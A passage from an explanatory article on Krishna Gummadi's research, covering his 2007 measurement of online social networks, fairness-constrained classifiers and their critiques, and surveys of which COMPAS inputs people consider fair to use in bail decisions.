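# Krishna Gummadi's research on fairness in machine learning and social computing

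## From measuring social networks to asking whether algorithms are fair

Krishna Gummadi is a computer scientist who studies systems in which large numbers of people interact through computers, and examines whether the algorithms in those systems treat people fairly. He completed his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2005 and that July joined the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), a German research institute with sites in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern. He became a director there on 1 June 2019, according to the MPI-SWS news page *AI, Computing and Society*. He also heads its Networked Systems group and holds a professorship at Saarland University, according to *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio* from MPI-SWS.

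The group's name fits his first subjects, which were home broadband, peer-to-peer networks and secure cloud computing. The fairness research came later. His group develops ways to train decision-making programs that do not discriminate, surveys people about which decisions they consider fair, and tests online platforms from outside to see how they treat users.

Gummadi calls the wider field social computing. His research page describes "societal-scale human-computer systems" through which people, organisations and governments interact, such as Facebook, Twitter, Yelp, Wikipedia and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Users and machines influence each other in these systems. For example, clicks raise a photograph's ranking, and the higher ranking brings it more clicks. His stated goals are to "Understand, Predict, and Control" the behaviour of both users and machines.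 In his lecture slides *Understanding, Predicting, & Influencing Human Decision Making*, Gummadi (2017) uses the milder "Influencing" instead of "Control", and acknowledges that social computing is "hard to define precisely".

### The 2007 network study

In July 2007 MySpace reported more than 190 million accounts and Orkut, Google's social network, 62 million. Outsiders knew little about how the people on such sites were linked, because most operators hesitated to share even anonymised data. For *Measurement and Analysis of Online Social Networks* (2007), Mislove, Marcon, Gummadi and two colleagues therefore used data that any visitor could see. Their programs, running on 58 machines, fetched one user's public list of friends, added every new name to a queue, and repeated the process for each name until the queue was empty. Between October 2006 and January 2007 they collected data on 11.3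 million users and 328 million links from four sites.

| Site | Users crawled | Links | Estimated share of all users | Links that run both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr (photographs) | 1.8 million | 22.6 million | 26.9% | 62.0% |
| LiveJournal (blogs) | 5.3 million | 77.4 million | 95.4% | 73.5% |
| Orkut (social network) | 3.1 million | 223.5 million | 11.3% | 100% |
| YouTube (videos) | 1.2 million | 4.9 million | unknown | 79.1% |

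The crawl's share of Flickr users looks low because Flickr showed whom a user linked to but not who linked to that user, so the crawl missed anyone no crawled user linked to. To find out who these people were, Mislove and colleagues generated 100,000 random Flickr account numbers, of which 6,902 belonged to real accounts. The crawl had found 1,859 of these and missed 5,043. Only 250 of the missed users had links into the crawled network, and about nine in ten of the rest linked to nobody, so most of the missed users hardly used the site's social features. The Orkut data are weaker. Orkut limited download speeds, and the researchers stopped after more than a month with about a ninth of its users. Partial crawls like this pick up too many well-connected people, and the researchers warned that their Orkut figures might not represent the whole network.

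They found that the social networks were structured quite differently from the Web. A few famous Web pages collect links from everywhere and rarely link back, whereas the users who made the most links on the social sites were largely the same ones who received the most. The top 1% by each count overlapped by more than 65%, compared with less than 20% for Web pages. Chains between users averaged between 4.25 and 5.88 links, depending on the site, while an earlier study of the Web had found an average of 16.12.

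Each network also had a dense core and a clustered fringe. When the researchers deleted the 10% of users with the most links, the largest connected group broke into millions of fragments of a few people each. They measured clustering by counting the links among each user's N contacts and dividing by N(N − 1), the number of possible links. The average on Flickr was 0.313, about 47,000 times the figure for a random network of the same size. People's contacts tend to know each other, and a small number of highly connected users link these cliques together.

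Mislove and colleagues pointed out that a message planted in the network's core, including spam, would spread fast, and that a malicious user who got into the core could look trustworthy to many people. They also had a log of 22,215 Flickr photo views from the Technical University of Munich. In 80.6% of those views, the visitor had followed links between users or was browsing further in a user's collection, while only 6.3% came from search. Flickr users in 2006 therefore mostly found pictures through other people. The complaints that Gummadi took up a decade later were about search results and news feeds, where algorithms select what people see.

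A second crawl of Flickr and YouTube in May 2007 suggested that the snapshot's findings still held after months of rapid growth. Flickr had grown by 38% and YouTube by 83%, but their basic structure had barely changed, apart from a jump in two-way links on YouTube after the site began to require both users' consent for a link.

In 2017 the study won the Test of Time Award from SIGCOMM, the computer-networking group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The award goes to papers 10 to 12 years old that are still useful. The citation in ACM SIGCOMM's *Test of Time Paper Award* calls the study "one of the first papers that examine multiple online social networks at scale" and credits its "novel measurement techniques" with a lasting influence on how people analyse and design social media. Calling the techniques novel is a little generous, since the researchers had taken much of their method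 from earlier studies of the Web. But the scale and the comparison of several sites were new, and the researchers checked unusually carefully for who was missing. They also gave the anonymised data to other researchers.

Gummadi's fairness work kept the 2007 study's approach of learning what a company's system does from its public interface, without the company's help, although the earlier study was not about whether Flickr treated its users fairly. Alan Mislove, who worked on that study as a doctoral student co-advised by Gummadi, later worked with him on audits of Facebook's advertising system.

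### Fairness as the participants see it

Gummadi's fullest statement of what he means by fairness is the summary of a grant proposal. In September 2018 MPI-SWS announced that the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, had awarded him an Advanced Grant of 2.49 million euros over five years for a project on the foundations of fair social computing. (His own biography gives 2017, the year of the call for proposals.)

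He began from three complaints about existing systems. The first was hidden bias in search and recommendation. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project's final report in the European Commission's research database, gives the example of the 2016 US election, when critics accused Google of slanted results on political topics and Facebook of spreading false stories and isolating voters among like-minded people. According to the report, such biases are often side effects of algorithms built to find stories that users will like. The second complaint was discrimination in prediction. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its accuracy differed between social groups. The third was opacity. People do not know which of their data a system uses, regulators cannot check whether it obeys the law, and even its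 designers may not understand what it has learned.

He drew four questions from these complaints. How can anyone tell whether a computation is fair? Which of two computations is fairer? How can one make an existing method fairer? How can one build a method that is fair by design? A regulator could answer only the first, while a court choosing between two risk-scoring products needs to answer the second. The other two are engineering problems, which are much harder to start on before the first has an answer.

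The project defines a computation as fair if it is "perceived as just by the participants subject to the computation", an unusual definition for a computer science project. A formula alone cannot establish fairness in this sense, because somebody has to ask the participants. The idea probably comes from organisational justice, the study of how fairly employees feel their employers treat them. According to the project's objective on CORDIS, Gummadi proposed ten principles under that field's headings: distributive fairness (outcomes), procedural fairness (how a system reaches them) and informational fairness (how much people can find out about either). Non-discrimination was the first of the ten and the one for which he already had results, in the form of "fairness constraints" (limits that a program must respect while it learns).

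One difficulty with defining fairness this way is that participants disagree. A borrower whom a bank turned down and one whom it accepted may see the same rule differently, and the definition does not settle whose view counts or how many people have to agree. Participants also cannot judge what they cannot see, so until someone deals with the opacity in Gummadi's third complaint, a system might pass as fair only because nobody knows how it works. Finally, Gummadi argues for caring about perceptions because people reject the results of a computation they think unjust and eventually leave. That may be true of Facebook users, but a defendant whom a court scores for risk cannot leave.

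Still, the definition makes surveys part of the research, which a purely mathematical one would not. By 2017 his group was asking people which facts about a defendant a court's risk tool should be allowed to use.

### One loan, two kinds of discrimination

Non-discrimination needs a more exact definition before a machine can apply it. In *Engineering a Fair Future*, a slide presentation, Gummadi starts from a moral definition: to discriminate is to "wrongfully impose a relative disadvantage" on people because of their membership in a social group such as a race or gender. He then points out that nearly every term in this definition is fuzzy, including what counts as a disadvantage, when it is wrongful, and what makes a decision "based on" group membership. He sees the computer scientist's job as replacing each of these terms with something measurable.

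A bank might keep records of past borrowers' income, how long they had held their job, their gender, and whether they repaid. A *classifier* is a program that learns from such cases to sort new ones into classes, here "grant the loan" and "refuse it". Gender is a *sensitive attribute*, a personal trait that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. If 100 men and 100 women apply, the classifier might grant loans to 60 of the men and 30 of the women.

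*Disparate treatment* occurs when a person's decision changes if only the sensitive attribute changes. To test for it, take a woman whom the classifier refused, alter the gender on her application, leave everything else as it was, and run the program again. If she now gets the loan, the bank has a problem. Writing f for the classifier and x for everything in the application except gender, the bank avoids disparate treatment when

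f(x, woman) = f(x, man) for every x.

*Disparate impact* occurs when groups receive the favourable decision at different rates, whatever anyone intended. No single application can reveal it. Writing P for the share of a group that gets a loan, the bank avoids disparate impact when

P(loan | woman) = P(loan | man),

and in the example the two sides are 30% and 60%.

Deleting the gender column ends disparate treatment, because the classifier no longer receives the applicant's gender, but it may do nothing for disparate impact. If the bank's female applicants have on average spent less time in their current jobs than the men, and the classifier gives weight to time in the job, the gap can remain. This happened in practice with COMPAS, whose makers left race out of the training data. Gummadi's slides show that it still made different errors for black and white defendants. The bank could close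 the gap by requiring fewer years in the job from women than from men, but then the same application would get different answers depending on gender, which is disparate treatment again.

MPI-SWS's *Research Spotlight* (2017), an article on the group's work, describes the corresponding ideals as parity in treatment and parity in impact, and warns that insisting on parity can make predictions much less accurate. The two definitions cover the first of Gummadi's ten principles, but they don't refer to what applicants think, so a bank could satisfy both and still have customers who felt wronged.

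### Two lines of work side by side

Gummadi has mapped social networks, exposed unfair algorithms, and built fair ones, but the dates of his work don't support a progression in that order from measurement to design. His own account of his methods can suggest one, because he describes using the findings of empirical studies to design working systems.

The group's first paper on fair learning, by Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez and Gummadi, appeared at a workshop in Lille in July 2015. MPI-SWS's *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems* lists no earlier fairness paper. The group followed it with studies of whether "trending" stories skew news coverage in October 2015, bias in political searches on social media in February 2017, and discrimination in targeted advertising in February 2018. It had therefore made its method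 for building fair classifiers public before most of its work on unfairness in real platforms.

Workshop papers are often early versions, and counting only full conference papers changes the order, because the fair-learning paper reached that stage in April 2017, two months after the search study. The gap is small either way. The group was also designing systems well before 2015. In April 2008, six months after the network study, Mislove, Gummadi and two colleagues presented Ostra, which uses trust between people to block unwanted messages. The group kept measuring after it had developed the fair classifiers. The publications CORDIS lists under *Foundations for Fair Social Computing* include a 2021 study of whether Amazon's recommendations favour its own brands, alongside new methods for fair decisions. Only the start of the sequence from measurement to fairness is clear, since the network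 study came eight years before any of the fairness papers.

The two lines of research also involved partly different people. Zafar, a doctoral student under Gummadi and Gomez-Rodriguez, was first author of the main papers on fair classifiers and a co-author of the search study. He finished his doctorate in 2019, worked at Bosch and Amazon Web Services, and is now a professor at Ruhr University Bochum, where he holds the Chair of AI and Society. Valera was a postdoctoral researcher in Gomez-Rodriguez's group and co-wrote the classifier papers. Valera has been a full professor at Saarland University since 2020 and is adjunct faculty at MPI-SWS. Gomez-Rodriguez is on the institute's faculty and leads its Human-Centric Machine Learning group; he was never Gummadi's student or postdoc.

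Adrian Weller, from outside the group, co-authored work on fair classifiers and the studies of what people consider fair. He is a Director of Research in Machine Learning at Cambridge and head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller*. Nina Grgić-Hlača was first author of the group's main papers on people's judgements of fairness. An undated speaker profile, Underline's *Nina Grgić-Hlača*, lists her as a doctoral student at two Max Planck institutes, advised by Gummadi and Christoph Engel of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. She previously earned a degree in information science and philosophy from the University of Zagreb.

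## Training classifiers that do not discriminate

The bank in the loan example could avoid disparate treatment or disparate impact, but seemingly not both. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to avoid both by using gender only while the classifier is learning. The training program uses each past applicant's gender to avoid rules that favour one group. The finished classifier doesn't receive an applicant's gender, so it passes the test for disparate treatment.

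### Fairness constraints

Their yardstick for disparate impact was the p%-rule, which requires the lower of two groups' acceptance rates to be at least p% of the higher:

min( P(accept | group 1) / P(accept | group 0), P(accept | group 0) / P(accept | group 1) ) ≥ p/100.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports a version of the rule with p set to 80. The bank falls short of this threshold because the ratio of its rates, 30% to 60%, is only 50%.

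It is hard to train a classifier on this rule directly. Training programs improve a classifier through many small adjustments that move its *decision boundary* (the line or surface between accepted and refused cases), but acceptance rates stay the same until the boundary passes over a case, and then they jump. The rates therefore don't indicate which way to move it. The rule is also non-convex, which means that a program can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but far from the best.

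Zafar and his co-authors replaced the rule with a quantity that changes smoothly, the *decision boundary covariance*:

(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d(x_i).

Here N is the number of people, z_i is 1 or 0 depending on person i's group, z̄ is the average of the z_i, and d(x_i) is person i's distance from the boundary, positive on the accepted side and negative on the other. Training minimises the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier fits past cases, while keeping the covariance between −c and c. A smaller c makes this limit stricter. For logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard ways of drawing such boundaries, the problem stays convex, so ordinary software can find the best solution.

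The researchers also turned the problem around. US law lets an employer defend some disparate impact as a "business necessity", provided that no less of it would do. The reversed version therefore minimises the size of the covariance under a cap on the loss:

L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*),

where θ stands for the numbers that fix the boundary, θ* is the ordinary unconstrained classifier, and γ is the extra loss the employer will accept. With γ = 0.05 the loss may rise by 5%. The cap can also apply person by person, for instance to guarantee that nobody whom the old classifier accepted now gets a refusal.

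Making a classifier fairer reduces its accuracy more when group membership is more closely linked to the outcome. In tests on two sets of 4,000 simulated people, the unconstrained classifier was right 87% of the time. Raising the p%-rule from 45% to 98% cut accuracy to 74% in the set with the weaker link, while raising it from 24% to 99% cut accuracy to 60% in the other.

The real data came from two public datasets. Adult covers 45,222 people and records whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. Bank covers 41,188 clients and records whether each signed up for a term deposit, with age (25 to 60, or outside that range) as the sensitive attribute. The journal version of *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) reports that unconstrained logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.846 on Adult and put 8% of women and 26% of men in the high-income class. On Bank, its accuracy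 was 0.911, and it predicted that 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% of the rest would sign up. Tightening c steadily narrowed both gaps with a modest loss of accuracy. In a variant that included the sensitive attribute as an input to the classifier, the Adult gap fell from 18 points to 9 with accuracy at 0.839, and the Bank gap fell to 1 point with accuracy at 0.908.

On the Adult dataset, the constraint closed the gap by moving women into the favoured class and men out of it. On the Bank dataset, it only moved younger and older clients out of the favoured class, so the result was more equal but no one gained.

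### When the stand-in fails

The covariance is only a substitute for what the researchers wanted to control, and a small illustration shows how it can mislead. Suppose group 1 has two applicants at distances 1 and 1, and group 0 has two at 4 and −2. Then z̄ is 0.5 and the covariance is

(1/4)(0.5·1 + 0.5·1 − 0.5·4 + 0.5·2) = 0.

The classifier passes the strictest possible constraint, yet it accepts 100% of group 1 and 50% of group 0.

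This happens because the covariance equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the difference between the two groups' average distances. The constraint therefore equalises averages, while disparate impact concerns how many people are above zero. A strict constraint can also rule out a classifier with no disparate impact. If the distances are 1 and −1 in one group and 3 and −1 in the other, both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, but the covariance is −0.25. Both versions of *Fairness Constraints* state that equal acceptance rates bring the covariance close to zero in a large sample, but this holds only for well-behaved data.

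Zafar and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that acceptance rates can differ even when the covariance is zero. In their example, one woman far above the boundary cancels out five women just below it, and the classifier accepts 17% of women and 50% of men. They attributed the problem to outliers, which one might remove before training. But group 0 in the illustration has no outliers; its members are just more spread out.

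Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) extended the objection to many of the relaxed constraints then in use. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, they found that a model can satisfy such constraints and still be "surprisingly unfair", and they proposed a formulation with theoretical guarantees on the fairness of its solution.

Researchers in 2026 still relax exact fairness, but they can say more about what the relaxation allows. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) treats exact fairness as unattainable in practice and sometimes undesirable. Its method blends the most accurate predictor with the best fair one, giving them weights of √α and 1 − √α, so α = 0.25 weights them equally. The paper bounds both error and unfairness for a finite sample. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) instead adds a penalty for unfairness and shows that as the penalty grows without limit,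 the groups' predictions merge into a single distribution, which zero covariance does not guarantee. Both methods predict numbers, such as a salary, rather than yes-or-no decisions, so they are successors to the 2017 idea but not direct replacements for it.

### The hair-length objection

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) doubted that a classifier trained this way really avoids disparate treatment, because a program without access to gender can close a gender gap only by using information correlated with gender. Their objection would apply even to a perfect stand-in.

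Lipton and his co-authors invented 2,000 job candidates and an employer that had always hired on experience alone. On average, the women had 5 years' experience and the men 11, and the women had longer hair. The researchers then trained a classifier on this hiring history, using the code that Zafar's team had published. It selected men and women at nearly equal rates by favoring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got before, while some long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

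They repeated the test on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Adding the constraint changed the classifier's decision from admission to rejection for 43 students, including five women whose other details resembled those of male applicants.

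Lipton and his co-authors preferred to use gender openly, with a separate cut-off score for each group. They proved that no group-blind rule can be more accurate at the same acceptance rates. Once the share of each group to accept is fixed, accuracy is highest when the decision-maker accepts the people in each group most likely to succeed, because any other rule with the same shares must accept a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group. On the admissions data, separate cut-offs reached a 78.3%-rule at the accuracy where the constraint reached 77.6%, its maximum. With a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy, the cut-offs reached about 100%.

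Zafar and colleagues' practical answer was that separate cut-offs require the decision-maker to know each applicant's gender, which privacy or anti-discrimination law may forbid. They also limited their claim to explicit disparate treatment, noting that US law also counts the deliberate use of a correlated trait as disparate treatment. The practical answer matters to a bank that is not allowed to ask about gender, but it does not help the short-haired women.

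*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the objection to incentives. In graduate admissions, the constraint would favour applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. It would therefore penalise women who wanted to enter male-dominated fields, which could deepen the injustice it was meant to reduce.

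### Disparate mistreatment

Equal acceptance rates make most sense when the past decisions in the training data are unreliable, as in hiring, where prejudice may have influenced them. Sometimes, though, a decision can later be checked against the facts, as when a police officer stops a pedestrian and searches for a weapon. For these cases, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed comparing error rates across groups in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. *Disparate mistreatment* occurs when these rates differ. In the police example, the false positive rate is the share of unarmed people who are stopped, and the false negative rate is the share of armed people who are not.

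Their example has six pedestrians and three hypothetical classifiers, which receive data on whether each pedestrian has a suspicious bulge in their clothing and whether they are near a crime scene.

| Pedestrian | Bulge | Near crime | Armed | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | pass |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | pass | stop |
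| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | pass | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | pass | stop | pass |

C1 gives the same answer to people who look the same, so it avoids disparate treatment. But it stops every man and only two of the three women, and it misses half the armed women and none of the armed men. C2 stops two men and two women, so it avoids disparate impact, but it treats Man 1 and Woman 1 differently and makes all its mistakes on women. Only C3 is free of disparate mistreatment, because it misses half the armed people in each group and stops every unarmed person.

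C3 is also the least accurate of the three classifiers, which is possible because equal error rates do not limit the number of errors. It classifies two of the six people correctly, compared with three for C1 and four for C2.

To train for equal error rates, the researchers changed their covariance to count only mistakes, replacing d(x) with min(0, y·d(x)), where y is 1 or −1 depending on the true outcome. This value is zero for a correct decision and grows more negative the further a wrong one lies from the boundary. Restricting the sum to people with y = −1 targets false positives. The new constraint is not convex, so the software uses heuristics that work well in practice but do not guarantee the best solution.

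The main test used data on 5,278 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS tool had scored in 2013 and 2014. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled the data and checked who reoffended within two years. Zafar's team trained their own classifier on the defendants' age, gender, race, prior offences and type of charge. Without constraints, it wrongly flagged 35% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 17% of white defendants who did not. It missed 31% of Black defendants who did reoffend and 61% of white defendants who did.

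They compared their method with two others. One, developed at the same time by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, leaves the trained classifier unchanged and then sets different cut-offs for each group, a technique known as *post-processing*. The other is a simple baseline they built themselves, which retrains the classifier with growing penalties for mistakes on the worse-off group. The gaps below are the error rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants when both kinds of error are constrained.

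| Test and method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, unconstrained | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| 2017, covariance | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| 2017, growing penalties | 0.660 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| 2017, Hardt et al. | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2019, unconstrained | 0.664 | 0.18 | −0.29 |
| 2019, covariance | 0.654 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 2019, growing penalties | 0.615 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
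| 2019, Hardt et al. | 0.632 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The 2017 result is weaker than it looks. The covariance method lost less accuracy than Hardt's but left an 11-point gap in false negative rates, and the simple baseline did about as well. Every method in this test also used race as an input, so none avoided disparate treatment, even though avoiding it was the main attraction of the covariance method.

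The 2019 rows come from a corrected method. Zafar and colleagues had originally averaged the false positive covariance over all defendants, but they realised that this could not fully remove the disparity when groups reoffend at different rates, so they now averaged over non-reoffenders only. The new figures are stronger evidence for the method, since both gaps nearly disappear and accuracy is two points higher than with Hardt's method, although the baseline proved unstable.

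In a second test in 2019, the constrained classifier lost more accuracy when it could not use race as an input. On 5,832 police stops in New York City, the unconstrained classifier had an accuracy of 0.751 and a false positive gap of 27 points. With race as an input, the constrained classifier had an accuracy of 0.726, and both gaps were 7 points. Without race, its accuracy fell to 0.642, with gaps of 5 and 4 points. The constraint can also equalise error rates by raising them, as with C3. On one artificial dataset, it cut accuracy from 0.81 to 0.58 and produced false positive rates of 80% and 85%.

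### What no classifier can do

Mistakes can also be counted in other ways. A defendant may care about the false positive rate, while a judge may want to know what share of the people the tool flags will not reoffend (the false discovery rate). Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that these goals conflict when two groups reoffend at different rates. In that case, no imperfect classifier can be equally well calibrated for both groups (so that a given prediction is equally reliable in either) and also have equal false positive and false negative rates, except for useless ones, such as a classifier that gives everybody the same answer.

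The conflict follows from how the rates fit together:

FPR = [r / (1 − r)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR),

where r is the share of the group that reoffends, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and FDR is the false discovery rate. In the COMPAS data r was 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If a tool had the same FDR and FNR for both groups, its false positive rate would have to be about 1.7 times as high for Black defendants, however well its designers meant. Equal acceptance rates conflict with equal error rates in a similar way when r differs.

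Zafar and colleagues accepted the result and tried to make the gaps small rather than eliminate them. Their method covers false positives and false negatives but not false discoveries, which they left to later work because the constraint was too hard to compute. People still have to decide which errors matter most, because that cannot be determined mathematically.

### Seven years of rivals

Hundreds of papers tried to improve on Hardt's post-processing. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested these claimed improvements with thousands of model evaluations on several tabular datasets. They found that post-processing could match or beat the trade-off between accuracy and fairness of every other method they could evaluate. Hardt was evaluating his own method, but the result agrees with Lipton's proof, and Zafar and colleagues had themselves found in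 2019 that post-processing gave the best trade-off on the Adult and Bank datasets.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group is now the leading method when designers are allowed to use race or gender in making decisions. Adding fairness constraints during training is mainly justified when they are not allowed to use that information.

### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

The Bank result, in which equality came from turning clients away, suggests another objection to strict equality, that it can leave one group worse off and nobody better off. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), with Adrian Weller as the new co-author, proposed two looser standards, both of which allow a separate classifier for each group. B_z(θ) denotes the share of group z that gets the favourable decision from classifier θ.

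*Preferred treatment* holds when no group would do better under another group's classifier:

B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′) for all groups z and z′.

Suppose a bank's rule for women gives loans to 30% of women, and its rule for men would give loans to only 20% of women. The women have no reason to want the men's rule. This idea of fairness comes from economists' work on envy-freeness, in which a division of goods is fair if nobody would swap their share for someone else's.

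*Preferred impact* compares the classifier with one that enforces equal acceptance rates, here called θ′, and requires every group to do at least as well:

B_z(θ) ≥ B_z(θ′) for every group z.

If strict equality would mean loans for 25% of each group, then giving loans to 40% of men and 30% of women satisfies this standard, because both groups receive more loans than they would under equality. The standard is modeled on John Nash's bargaining problem, in which two parties divide a surplus, or receive a fixed allocation if they cannot agree. Here, strict equality serves as that fixed allocation.

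Separate classifiers help most when different facts predict success in different groups. On data for 20,000 simulated people, the unconstrained classifiers had an accuracy of 0.87, and requiring strict equality in both treatment and impact lowered this to 0.57. Accuracy was 0.76 with preferred impact and 0.87 with preferred treatment. On the COMPAS, Adult and New York police data, preferred treatment was about as accurate as no constraint. Preferred impact was more accurate than strict equality on all three datasets, with the largest gain on the police data.

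Requiring both standards together did slightly worse than strict equality on the Adult dataset. A strictly equal classifier already meets both standards, so in theory ideal training would do at least as well when requiring both. The loss must therefore come from the training. The researchers suspected that splitting the data by group had left each classifier with too few examples.

They argued that preferred treatment avoids the charge of reverse discrimination because no group would want to switch to another group's rule. That seems optimistic, since a man whom the bank refuses under the men's rule but would have accepted under the women's has suffered disparate treatment, whatever men as a group prefer. The researchers recognised that individuals may disagree with their group and left the problem for later. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018), which studies envy between individuals, calls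 the group version "fundamentally different" and notes that the results supporting that version are purely empirical.

Preferred treatment also permits large gaps in acceptance rates. In the test on synthetic data, the classifiers that satisfied it accepted 20% of one group and 84% of the other. They met the condition because the second group's rule would have accepted only 17% of the first group, whose members might still have envied the second group's acceptance rate. The researchers assumed that a group prefers whichever rule accepts more of its members, but did not ask people whether this was true.

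## Finding out what people consider fair

The standards that Zafar and his co-authors proposed all apply to a classifier's decisions, such as which applicants get a loan or which pedestrians the police stop. They concern distributive fairness, the fairness of outcomes. A system can be fair in that sense and still lack procedural fairness, which depends partly on the information it uses. The COMPAS questionnaire, for instance, asks whether a defendant's father or mother was ever arrested. A tool that used the answer might make equally few mistakes about Black and white defendants, but a defendant could still object to staying in jail because of something a parent did.

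The questionnaire has 137 questions on ten topics, and none of them asks about race or gender, so a ban on using those traits does not settle which questions are fair. Nina Grgić-Hlača studied this problem with Gummadi, Weller, Zafar and Elissa Redmiles, who was then at the University of Maryland. Most earlier researchers had started from a definition of fairness and designed systems to satisfy it. In their lecture slides, *Understanding and Accounting for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues call that approach normative and their own descriptive, because they ask people what they think is fair.

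### Which facts about a defendant people accept

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues told people that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail before trial. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was to use information about each of the ten COMPAS topics. The main survey had 196 experienced workers from Mechanical Turk and 380 people from a panel that roughly matched the US census. The Mechanical Turk ratings are below, where "fair" means a rating of 5 to 7 and "unfair" means a rating of 1 to 3.

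| Input | Example of what COMPAS asks about | Mean rating | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | type of offence | 6.38 | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | parole violations | 6.37 | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | drug use as a juvenile | 4.84 | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | trouble paying bills | 4.49 | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | skill at sweet-talking people | 3.87 | 46% | 44% |
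| Criminal attitudes | whether the hungry may steal | 3.63 | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | local crime | 3.14 | 30% | 64% |
| Family's and friends' criminal history | friends' arrests | 2.78 | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | feeling left out | 2.70 | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | high school grades | 2.70 | 21% | 71% |

Most respondents thought that five of the ten inputs were unfair to use. The panel ranked the inputs similarly but agreed less among themselves.

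To explain these ratings, the researchers proposed that people judge an input by eight properties. They took reliability, relevance and privacy from the law of evidence. Volitionality comes from the philosophical view that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for their luck. The other four concern cause and effect. For example, an input can cause a vicious cycle if courts jail people for having friends with criminal records, because the friends of those jailed then have one more friend with a record.

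Respondents rated each input on all eight properties. The last column below shows how the odds of calling an input fair changed with each extra point on a property's seven-point scale. A number above 1 means the property made an input seem fairer.

| Property | What respondents judged | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | whether anyone can assess the information reliably | × 1.27 |
| Relevance | whether it is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
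| Privacy | whether it is private | × 0.95 |
| Volitionality | whether a person can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| Causes outcome | whether it can cause someone to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Causes vicious cycle | whether using it can start such a cycle | × 0.84 |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | whether using it can harm legally protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Caused by group membership | whether belonging to such a group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |

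The two properties most closely related to discrimination had no significant effect. People may still care about discrimination, since respondents agreed least about these two properties and none of the ten inputs was race or gender.

The researchers then trained a single classifier to predict from a person's ratings of the eight properties whether that person would call the input fair. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. Guessing "fair" every time would have been right for 57% of the workers' judgements. Most of the classifier's errors were on mild opinions. It got 36% of the "slightly unfair" ratings wrong, but only 1% of the ratings at the top of the scale.

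To measure agreement, they used a score based on entropy,

consensus = 1 + (Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln K,

where K is the number of possible answers and p_k is the share of people who gave answer k. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the answers are evenly spread. With the ratings grouped into fair, neutral and unfair, consensus was 0.78 for current charges and 0.14 for personality. Agreement was also low on the properties that involve cause and effect, whichever input people were rating, and higher on relevance, reliability and privacy for at least some inputs.

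Because one classifier worked for nearly everybody, the researchers concluded that people share much of their moral reasoning and mainly disagree about facts, such as whether a bad neighbourhood leads people to reoffend. They hoped that better data on causes could settle some of these disputes. They also warned that it would be hard to get people to agree on the diagram of causes that some fair-learning methods start from.

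The conclusion depends heavily on relevance, which was by far the strongest predictor and is not a purely factual matter. Someone who believes that school grades should play no part in a bail decision may call them irrelevant for that reason. The researchers ran a separate survey without the fairness question and got almost the same property ratings, so asking about fairness had not distorted the answers much. But "relevant" and "fair to use" may still partly mean the same thing to people.

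### Building a classifier from people's judgements

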